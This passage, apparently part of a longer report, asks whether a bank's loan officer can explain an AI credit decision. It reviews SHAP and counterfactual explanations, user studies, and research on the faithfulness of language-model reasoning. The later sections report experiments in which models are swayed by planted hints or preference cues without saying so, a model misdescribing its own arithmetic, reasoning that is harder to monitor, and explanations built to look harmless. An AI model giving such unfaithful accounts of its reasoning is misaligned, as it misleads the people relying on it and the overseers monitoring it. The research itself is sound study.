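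Newer experiments found that people can be quite accurate about how they make choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately, so participants were probably not just inferring the weights from their own choices.

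About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the results remained strong when those participants were excluded. People were much less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

The loan officer's task somewhat resembles these experiments, since an application is also a list of features. But the participants were expressing their own preferences and had no reason to hide an influence from themselves, whereas an officer whose job is to exercise independent judgement may not want to admit that the label decided the matter. Still, Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is obvious and plausible, and a label on a screen is both. The officer's account of the label's role is therefore useful, but it would be more reliable if the officer had written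 down a provisional decision before seeing the label.

### One standard or two

Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposals for explaining AI set a higher standard for machines than for people, which may be unfair if people explain their own decisions imperfectly. Zerilli and colleagues point out that loan decisions often depend on hunches, and quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed applicant than to a dishevelled one. A few sentences about the factors that mattered are usually enough from the credit checker, and nobody asks for an account of what happened in their brain.

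Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to explanations that describe a system's inner workings in more detail than people need to judge or challenge a decision. They argue that an explanation should resemble the practical reasons a person would give. For example, an insurer could say that its model predicted an accident mainly because the driver was young and often drove at night.

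People may demand more explanation of AI outputs partly because they overrate how well they understand each other. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports, argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making and so worry more about algorithms. Cadario and colleagues' results on doctors and medical algorithms suggest the same.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their first argument uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's automatic stability system, which then pushed the nose down. In the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the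 design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more responsibility for getting the design right.

Their second argument is that some models have no reasons that anyone could put into words. A neural network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel colours that doesn't correspond to any feature a person would recognise, such as an ear or a tail. Another program might offer an approximation in ordinary language, but nobody could confirm that it matched what the network had computed.

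Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that people's hidden thought processes are at least similar from person to person and change slowly, so others have had a long time to learn what can go wrong. AI systems differ from one another in their data and goals, and they change quickly. A biased loan officer is likely to be biased in familiar ways, while a model might discriminate through a combination of factors nobody has thought to check.

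People can also adjust their later decisions to match the reasons they give. A loan officer who tells an applicant that he was refused because of missed payments gives colleagues and customers grounds to complain if the next applicant with the same record gets a loan. A program that produces an explanation of a model's output usually has no effect on what the model does next.

The case for a higher standard is convincing where a faulty design could harm many people, because one model may decide thousands of applications and repeat the same mistake each time. But the extra explanation it requires is about the design, which the officer, unlike the bank or the provider, cannot investigate. Zerilli and colleagues' standard is closer to what an officer could manage, but the officer could not name the factors that counted most unless a person or tool had identified them correctly.

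## Do explanation tools let an operator explain a model's output?

Explanation tools can give a loan officer more than a bare label, such as a list of the factors behind it or a change that would have led to approval. Most of them use a separate program to analyse the model after it has produced its output. The result is usually a correct answer to a narrow mathematical question. An officer who treats it as the answer to a broader question, such as what the applicant should do next, can mislead the applicant even when the calculation is correct.

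### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the model's prediction. In effect, SHAP reveals the facts to the model one at a time and credits each fact with how far it moves the prediction up or down. Since that movement can depend on which facts came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

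Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the credit that goes to fact j. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts other than j, including the empty set. The number of facts in S is |S|. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, and 0! counts as 1. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the facts in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The right-hand bracket is how much that average changes when fact j is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in S come before j.

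Suppose a bank's model predicts risk from only two facts: whether an applicant recently changed jobs and whether they have a short credit history. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The model predicts a 70% risk for applicants with both and 10% for everyone else.

An applicant has both. Measured from the "neither" case, there are two orders to consider. If the job change comes first, the risk stays at 10% and the job change gets no credit. The short credit history then takes the risk to 70% and gets 60 points. In the other order, the job change gets the 60 points. The average is the same for each fact:

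½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 10) = 30 points

The sum is correct, since 10 + 30 + 30 = 70. But once the job is no longer recent, the risk would fall to 10% and the bank would approve the loan. The officer sees 30 points beside the job change and tells the applicant that the risk will fall only to 40%, which is still too high for a loan. This discourages the applicant from reapplying.

The officer's reasoning would have been correct for a different model with the same SHAP chart:

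| Model | Neither | Job change only | Short history only | Both | Credit for each fact when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts interact | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30 points |
| Facts add up | 10% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

In an additive model, each fact contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, so subtracting a fact's credit shows what would happen without it. When facts interact, the credit is an average over several situations, and the applicant may not be in any of them. The officer can't tell from the chart which kind of model the bank has.

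The points each fact gets also depend on the starting point. SHAP programs commonly measure from the average prediction across many people, not from a case with neither fact. Suppose half the bank's applicants have a recent job change and, independently, half have a short credit history. In the model with interacting facts, the average risk is then 25%, and each fact gets 22.5 points instead of 30, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. For another applicant, with a recent job change but a long credit history, the program would assign 7.5 points of risk to the job change, even though that applicant's risk would be 10% with or without it.

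Looking at more charts does not always correct a mistaken impression. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor sees that SHAP gives age a negative value for a 43-year-old patient and a value of zero for a 53-year-old. It seems to follow that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But the paper shows a case where the SHAP values for age rise from patient to patient, yet increasing only the age of one of those patients lowers the prediction. This can happen because the SHAP values for other facts, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age.

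### The smallest change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation would have served the applicant with the new job better. A tool that produces one searches for a change to the inputs that moves the prediction across the bank's threshold. It could have correctly shown that the bank would have approved the loan if the job change had not been recent, or that a longer credit history would have been enough.

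In its strict form, the tool must find the smallest such change. Somebody has to define "smallest", for example by deciding how much extra income counts as much as one more year of age.

A counterfactual explanation holds for one imaginary applicant, and readers must add assumptions to use it. Günther and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would bring her balance to $14,000 at age 34.

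The explanation shows only that the model would approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. She will be two years older when she reapplies, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that her age won't matter, that nothing else will, or that a higher income and a balance above $14,000 can only help. A friend with similar finances might also take the letter as advice, but would then be assuming that the model treats similar people alike.

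Some models break all these assumptions. A random forest can divide applicants into many small groups, and it may approve the group that contains the suggested values but refuse every group around it. In one example, the model would have again refused an applicant who worked slightly more hours than the counterfactual suggested. The researchers accept that a bank would be unlikely to want such an odd model. But neither an applicant reading the letter nor a loan officer who sees only the tool's output can tell whether the bank has one.

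With a counterfactual, the officer can therefore name one change that would have produced a different output, which passes a narrow version of the change test. The officer can't tell from the counterfactual whether a slightly different change would also work, which the applicant is likely to ask next.

### When an explanation rules nothing out

The interacting and additive models in the table produce the same output and explanation for one applicant but treat other applicants differently. Günther and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a general test of whether an explanation contains any information about a model beyond the output.

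Before seeing any output, the reader has a range of models in mind that this one could be, such as any decision tree. Seeing the output for one applicant rules out the models that would have given that applicant a different output. Seeing the explanation as well rules out the models that would not have produced that explanation. The explanation is useful only if it further narrows down how the model might treat other people.

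Suppose we draw a random sample of other applicants and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if it has some chance of shortening this list, and uninformative if, with probability 1, the list stays the same however large the sample is. The reader of an uninformative explanation learns nothing certain about what the model would do with any such group of applicants.

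The paper proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, meaning that there is no limit on how many questions it asks in a row. The idea of the proof is to build a tree that gives the sampled applicants any outputs one likes but leaves the explanation unchanged:

1. The SHAP credits for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as precisely the same income.
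2. If every value varies continuously, a random sample will almost certainly contain nobody who shares one.
3. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a tiny group of their own and give that group any output.
4. The tree can then adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average, so the original applicant's credits stay the same.

Limiting the tree's depth blocks this construction. A tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight final groups, so it cannot put each person in a large sample in a separate group. Matching a particular SHAP explanation for one person then restricts the tree's possible outputs for everyone else.

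Counterfactuals fail similarly, because a deep tree can put the suggested applicant in a tiny group too. The exception is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one, since everyone closer to the original applicant must then get the same refusal. But practical tools search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Collecting more explanations does not help either, because the proofs hold for any finite number of them.

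The theorem limits everyday use less than it may seem to. It covers only what a reader can conclude with certainty, while an officer may accept a probable conclusion, and the paper leaves open whether many explanations together could support one. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, but real credit files contain many yes-or-no facts that applicants share. In the two-fact example, the SHAP chart does rule out some models, such as one that ignores job changes.

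The theorem also doesn't establish how simple a model has to be. Any known limit on a tree's depth makes SHAP informative in the technical sense, even if the limit is so high that the reader learns almost nothing from the explanation. An additive model may not be simple enough either. If the effect of income can jump up and down from one pound to the next, the credit SHAP assigns to an income of £2,400 reveals nothing about the effect of an income of £2,410.

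The result does show that better charts or training cannot solve the whole problem, because neither can help anyone find information that the explanation does not contain. The bank can add that information because it has access to its own model. It can check, for instance, the range of balances over which the advice to save holds. The 2026 paper proposes printing such limits beside the explanation, on an "explanation card".

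### Two tools, two answers

An officer with more than one explanation tool may get conflicting explanations of the same label. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a tool indicate that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, while another tool indicated that it counted towards granting it.

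The researchers then compared six tools, including a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. They measured whether the tools picked the same top factors, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction. The tools often disagreed. They tended to disagree more on German credit records, with 20 facts about each applicant, than on criminal justice records, with seven. Disagreement was similar or greater when the model was a neural network rather than a simpler model.

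Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. For the applicant with a recent job change and a short credit history, a tool that removes one fact at a time would attribute 60 percentage points of the risk to each, because removing either lowers the risk from 70% to 10%. SHAP attributes 30 to each. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Disagreement about whether a bankruptcy helped or hurt is harder to excuse, since an applicant would expect a definite answer.

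Krishna and colleagues showed machine learning researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations from different tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to decide. A loan officer is unlikely to do better, and might never learn of the disagreement, because the bank would probably install only one tool.

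That gives the bank some freedom to choose the reasons its applicants receive. It might choose a tool for convenience, but it could also choose one whose explanations rarely include an embarrassing factor. Günther and colleagues cite research on how a developer can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. An officer would pass on such explanations in good faith.

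*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more often. That would spare the officer some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the tools are accurate either. For example, two tools could both give each fact 30 points, and the officer would still draw the wrong conclusion about the job change.

### Do people decide better with explanations?

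An explanation that reveals little about the model in general might still help someone judge a particular output. Researchers test this by comparing the decisions of people who see only the output with those of people who also see an explanation. Two medical experiments from the early 2020s substantially weakened the hope that explanations would protect people from bad advice.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician considered 17 cases. Twelve included a recommendation supposedly from a machine learning model, but the researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one, based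 on five specialists' ratings of the possible drugs.

Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. They did worst, at 0.262, when the wrong advice came with an explanation listing four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Their confidence in their decisions was the same as without advice, at 3.67 out of 5.

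There is only weak evidence that the explanation made the bad advice more harmful. Wrong advice with no explanation produced a score of 0.298, and the margins of error around the two figures overlap widely. The experiment shows more clearly that the explanations did not protect clinicians from mistakes. Familiarity with machine learning did not protect them either. Clinicians who reported more familiarity tended to be slightly more confident and slightly less accurate.

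In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used real models and gave clinicians a better chance of spotting the fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some AI predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured patches laid over a chest X-ray to show the areas that most influenced the model.

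The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted bones, which show signs of age, instead of the lungs, where a doctor would look for pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with heatmaps doing anything from slightly lowering accuracy to raising it by about seven points, so they may help somewhat, but they clearly did not restore accuracy to its level without AI.

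Newer research is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected the performance of people using AI advice. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Results also conflict outside medicine. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled earlier experiments to try to reconcile them.

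The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Haag drew on 4,589 participants to compare decisions made with explained AI advice to decisions made with no help. An improvement in that comparison could come entirely from the AI's prediction. Studies that measure all three situations tend to find that the prediction does most of the work:

| Task | No AI | AI output alone | AI output and explanation |
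|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing respiratory failure, standard models | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Diagnosing respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% correct | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Reading brain scans | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Estimating the age of a pregnancy | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days | Slightly less, not significant |

The brain scan figures come from a study of 35 neurosurgeons covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, and the last increase, from 87.7% to 88.5%, was not significant. The pregnancy figures come from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, published in 2025. The average effect in that study was small, but clinicians differed greatly, and some improved with explanations while others got worse. Those who found the explanations helpful were more likely to have improved, so people can sometimes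 tell whether an explanation has helped them.

Making explanations more convincing does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions made more accurate decisions than the AI did. The share was similar among people who also read neutral explanations, and lower in the groups that read explanations designed to persuade.

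It may be more useful to keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people received AI advice with explanations. In 11 conditions, combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the explained advice. An officer could supply the independent judgement by writing down a provisional decision before seeing the label, but this would not explain the label.

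### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations help in some tasks. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 online participants decided whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. People who saw an AI prediction with an explanation did better than those who saw the prediction alone. The benefit was larger when participants were unsure of themselves or the AI's stated confidence was high. Explanations also made people more likely to correct a mistaken first impression, even when the AI's answer was wrong.

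*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps to explain why the results vary. It reanalysed one experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts and another in which they judged whether a text was positive or negative. Few people know the signs of a deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation in that experiment improved people's decisions. Most readers can already tell whether a text is positive or negative, so explanations gave them little useful new information and hardly helped.

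*Beyond AI advice* fits this account. Explained advice beat the combination of independent judgements in only three conditions, all from a study of fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, so their independent judgements had little to add.

The benefit also depends largely on whether an explanation lets people verify the output, according to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. The loan officer can easily check "two missed payments, in March and April" against the bank statements, but a score of 0.31 for "payment behaviour" gives the officer nothing to look up. If the statements show that both payments arrived on time, the officer has found a mistake in a few minutes that might otherwise have taken a review of the whole file.

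Checking the statements verifies the data but not the prediction. A visible clue can also be hard to use. A clinician who saw coloured bones in a heatmap had to know what the colours meant, notice that bones were irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

Explanation tools therefore have a modest use in lending. They can direct the officer to a few facts worth checking and give the applicant something specific to dispute, which helps with the error test and the challenge test. It matters less here if the officer misunderstands SHAP's 30 points, as long as the officer uses the chart to decide what to check and doesn't promise the applicant anything based on the points.

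### Models simple enough to read

A bank could avoid many of these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation tool. With a short scorecard, the officer can add up the points, see why the applicant fell short and work out what a different answer would have scored. The explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions rather than rely on after-the-event explanations.

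Simple models are often less accurate than complex ones at interpreting images or language, but in some fields they perform about as well. A lender would have to compare the two on its own records. If the simple model is nearly as accurate, the lender loses little by using it and gets reasons that its staff can check.

But people do not necessarily make better decisions with a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and participants either saw how much each fact counted or did not. The researchers adjusted the models to make the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so that only the presentation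 differed.

Participants who saw the two-fact model's workings were much better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people using the eight-fact model with hidden workings, and they were not better at noticing a serious mistake. The model put a high value on bathrooms, so its price for a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, at $1.5 million. On average, people who could see either model's workings stayed closer to that price than people who could not, and those with the two-fact model estimated $1.48 million.

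A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, produced the same pattern. The pattern disappeared in the third, where participants estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, which may have made them look more carefully at the flats. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible workings had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the flat was unusual. People who saw the workings again corrected the price less than people who did not, except when they were warned, in which case they corrected it as much.

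The participants were members of the public pricing flats, not officers assessing loans. But the result resembles that of the Financial Conduct Authority's newer study of credit decisions. In that study, people who saw the exact rule were less likely to challenge a refusal that ignored a large income.

There is also a limit to how much information a person can take in. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the weights of all eight facts were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group using a model, including those who saw no weights, even though the model was a sum that anyone could have worked out with a calculator. A bank that wants its officers to explain a scorecard may therefore have to keep it very short, or let the computer do the sum and show only the few lines that matter to the applicant.

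## If the model explains itself in words, can the operator pass that on?

Unlike a scorecard, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can reply when a loan officer asks why an applicant was refused. Suppose a bank uses one to read each applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters and label the applicant "high risk" or "low risk". If the officer types "Why?", the model might reply that the applicant missed two payments last year and now earns less. The officer needs no training to read this reply and could paste it straight into the refusal letter.

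The reply is a mechanism explanation, but the model generates it like any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow the words so far. That process doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the label.

The officer has even less to rely on if a separate scoring model produced the label and a chatbot only comments on it. The chatbot receives only what the bank's software sends it. If that includes SHAP scores, the chatbot can turn them into sentences, but any faults in the scores will carry over. If it includes only the label, the chatbot's explanation is a guess, though it may still leave the officer overconfident, as fluent answers did in the chatbot experiment with students.

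### What the officer can see

Many language models now write out their working before they answer, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model uses what it has written so far as it continues, so the trace can affect the answer. For a loan application, the trace might run to several pages. It might cover a gap in employment, go back to the missed payments and end with a rating of "high risk".

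A summary shortens the trace, perhaps to "Reviewed payment history and job stability". If the model explains its answer afterwards, it writes new text, which may correctly describe what caused the answer but cannot have been part of the cause.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek made the full reasoning traces of its R1 model available. An officer using a mainstream chatbot will therefore usually see a summary, and can ask for an explanation afterwards. A bank can see full traces if it runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

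Companies have reasons to withhold the traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions that competitors could train their own models on them, and that they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. It recommends giving access to qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. An ordinary bank would not qualify, so its officer would be passing on a summary of a trace that nobody at the bank had read.

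### Planting a hint

Even a full trace may leave out what decided the answer. Researchers usually cannot look up the true cause of an answer, so they create one:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
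4. They check whether the explanation in those cases mentions the hint.

If the model switches from B to C and writes a page of chemistry supporting C without mentioning the professor, its explanation has left out something that caused the switch. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers have to estimate how many answers would have changed without the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they gave the models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and produced plausible arguments for it. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

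Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave the models six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's technical data. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

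In the bank's files, a hint might be a colleague's note reading "I have a bad feeling about this one". If the note changes the label to "high risk" but the explanation lists only the missed payments, the officer will unknowingly send the applicant a misleading letter.

The test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not that it is complete. An explanation that mentions the planted hint may still omit other influences. If the hint is missing, the explanation may still be partly right, because the missed payments could have influenced the output as well as the note.

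### Influences from the applicant's file

A model that assesses loans takes much of its information from documents, which makes omissions more likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the answer might depend on the user's outlook. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received material suggesting that the user was, for example, liberal or conservative. This material came either in the user's message or from a software tool, as if the model had searched the user's email. The material either stated the preference in a summary or left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

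Mentioning the preference was not enough to count as faithful. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. The researchers then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose trace records the decision)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the traces for 20 of those 50 record the decision, the silent share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30% of all answers.

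Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how it reached the models. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in silent share between tool results and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

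The questions were matters of opinion, and a credit assessment may leave less room for such influences. Another language model judged whether each trace recorded a decision. A second judging model gave higher rates for every model tested, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the main pattern held.

### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Planted hints reveal only some of the ways a trace can mislead. Davies and Bearman describe three. The model may settle on an answer early and then produce reasons for it. It may need to write the trace to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the calculation. Or the exact wording of the trace may carry information that a reader cannot see.

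Planted hints help detect the first problem. To test for the second, researchers alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether the answers get worse. To test for the third, they reword the trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the original wording contributed to the answers in a way that a reader would have missed.

Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests. A buyer also cannot assume that good results on one test carry over to the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that methods for making traces more faithful target particular measures, and that the gains may not transfer. A bank whose supplier advertises "faithful reasoning" should therefore ask which test the supplier used.

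The trend among the newest commercial models is mixed. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without writing a trace. If a model can reach the label "high risk" without writing its reasoning down, the trace it does write may contain little of the reasoning behind the label.

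Other evidence favours self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues, whose work Davies and Bearman cite, evaluated 18 leading models and concluded that the models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation such as "I treat missed payments as serious" could help an officer predict many labels while leaving out the colleague's note that decided the label in this case.

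### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal steps, using methods from a field called mechanistic interpretability. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret and traced how those parts affected one another. They then changed the corresponding activity in the real model to check whether its answer changed as expected.

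One of their examples was 36 + 59. The model worked along two paths at once:

- one path estimated the size of the answer, adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 and arriving somewhere near 92;
- the other path dealt with the last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5.

Together the two paths gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which it had not used. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

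The model probably learned to do addition separately from learning to describe it. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, and presumably no descriptions of the two paths it uses. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people make a similar error, because they tend to explain their own choices with plausible causes that may not be the real ones.

An operator could not have discovered the mismatch by checking the reply, because the answer was right and every step of the explanation was valid. A valid explanation is enough for somebody who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95, since the schoolbook method proves it however the model reached its answer. Similarly, if the bank statements confirm two missed payments, the officer may decide that they justify a refusal. The officer can then honestly give them as a reason for the decision, but does not know whether the missed payments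 caused the label. This matters because the GDPR requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data.

The example does not show how often such mismatches happen. It concerns one simple sum and a model from 2024, and the researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

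An unfaithful explanation might still help people judge whether an answer is correct. Palod and colleagues tested this with questions from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school, so they knew some maths, physics and chemistry but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

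The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. False trust, in the last column, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | False trust |
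|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Seeing arguments both for and against an answer misled people least. The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, while the trace made them accept more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues state in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their own figures false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer.

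The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

The results also varied with what people knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they might find it judged only 47.4% of answers correctly without an explanation, slightly worse than guessing. A summary raised this to 51.8%, and the other explanations raised it to between 61.0% and 64.0%. Summaries, which most commercial products show, were therefore the least useful kind of explanation for people with partial knowledge. The answers this group accepted were wrong 44.9% of the time after reading a summary, compared with 35.7% after reading both sides.

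Every kind of explanation helped people who could not solve the problem. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one, depending on the kind. The full trace helped most, slightly more than arguments for and against, but people who saw it still misjudged about two in five answers.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so the arguments could not show how R1 had reached its answer.

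Participants also could not rely on how helpful a trace seemed to tell whether the answer was correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A trace that is hard to follow may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between what people like and what helps them. In the study, 204 people saw a language model's reasons either as text or as a diagram of arguments and objections. The diagrams made people better at judging when to trust the model on verbal problems, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, people found the diagrams more engaging, even though the diagrams made them worse at judging when to trust the model.

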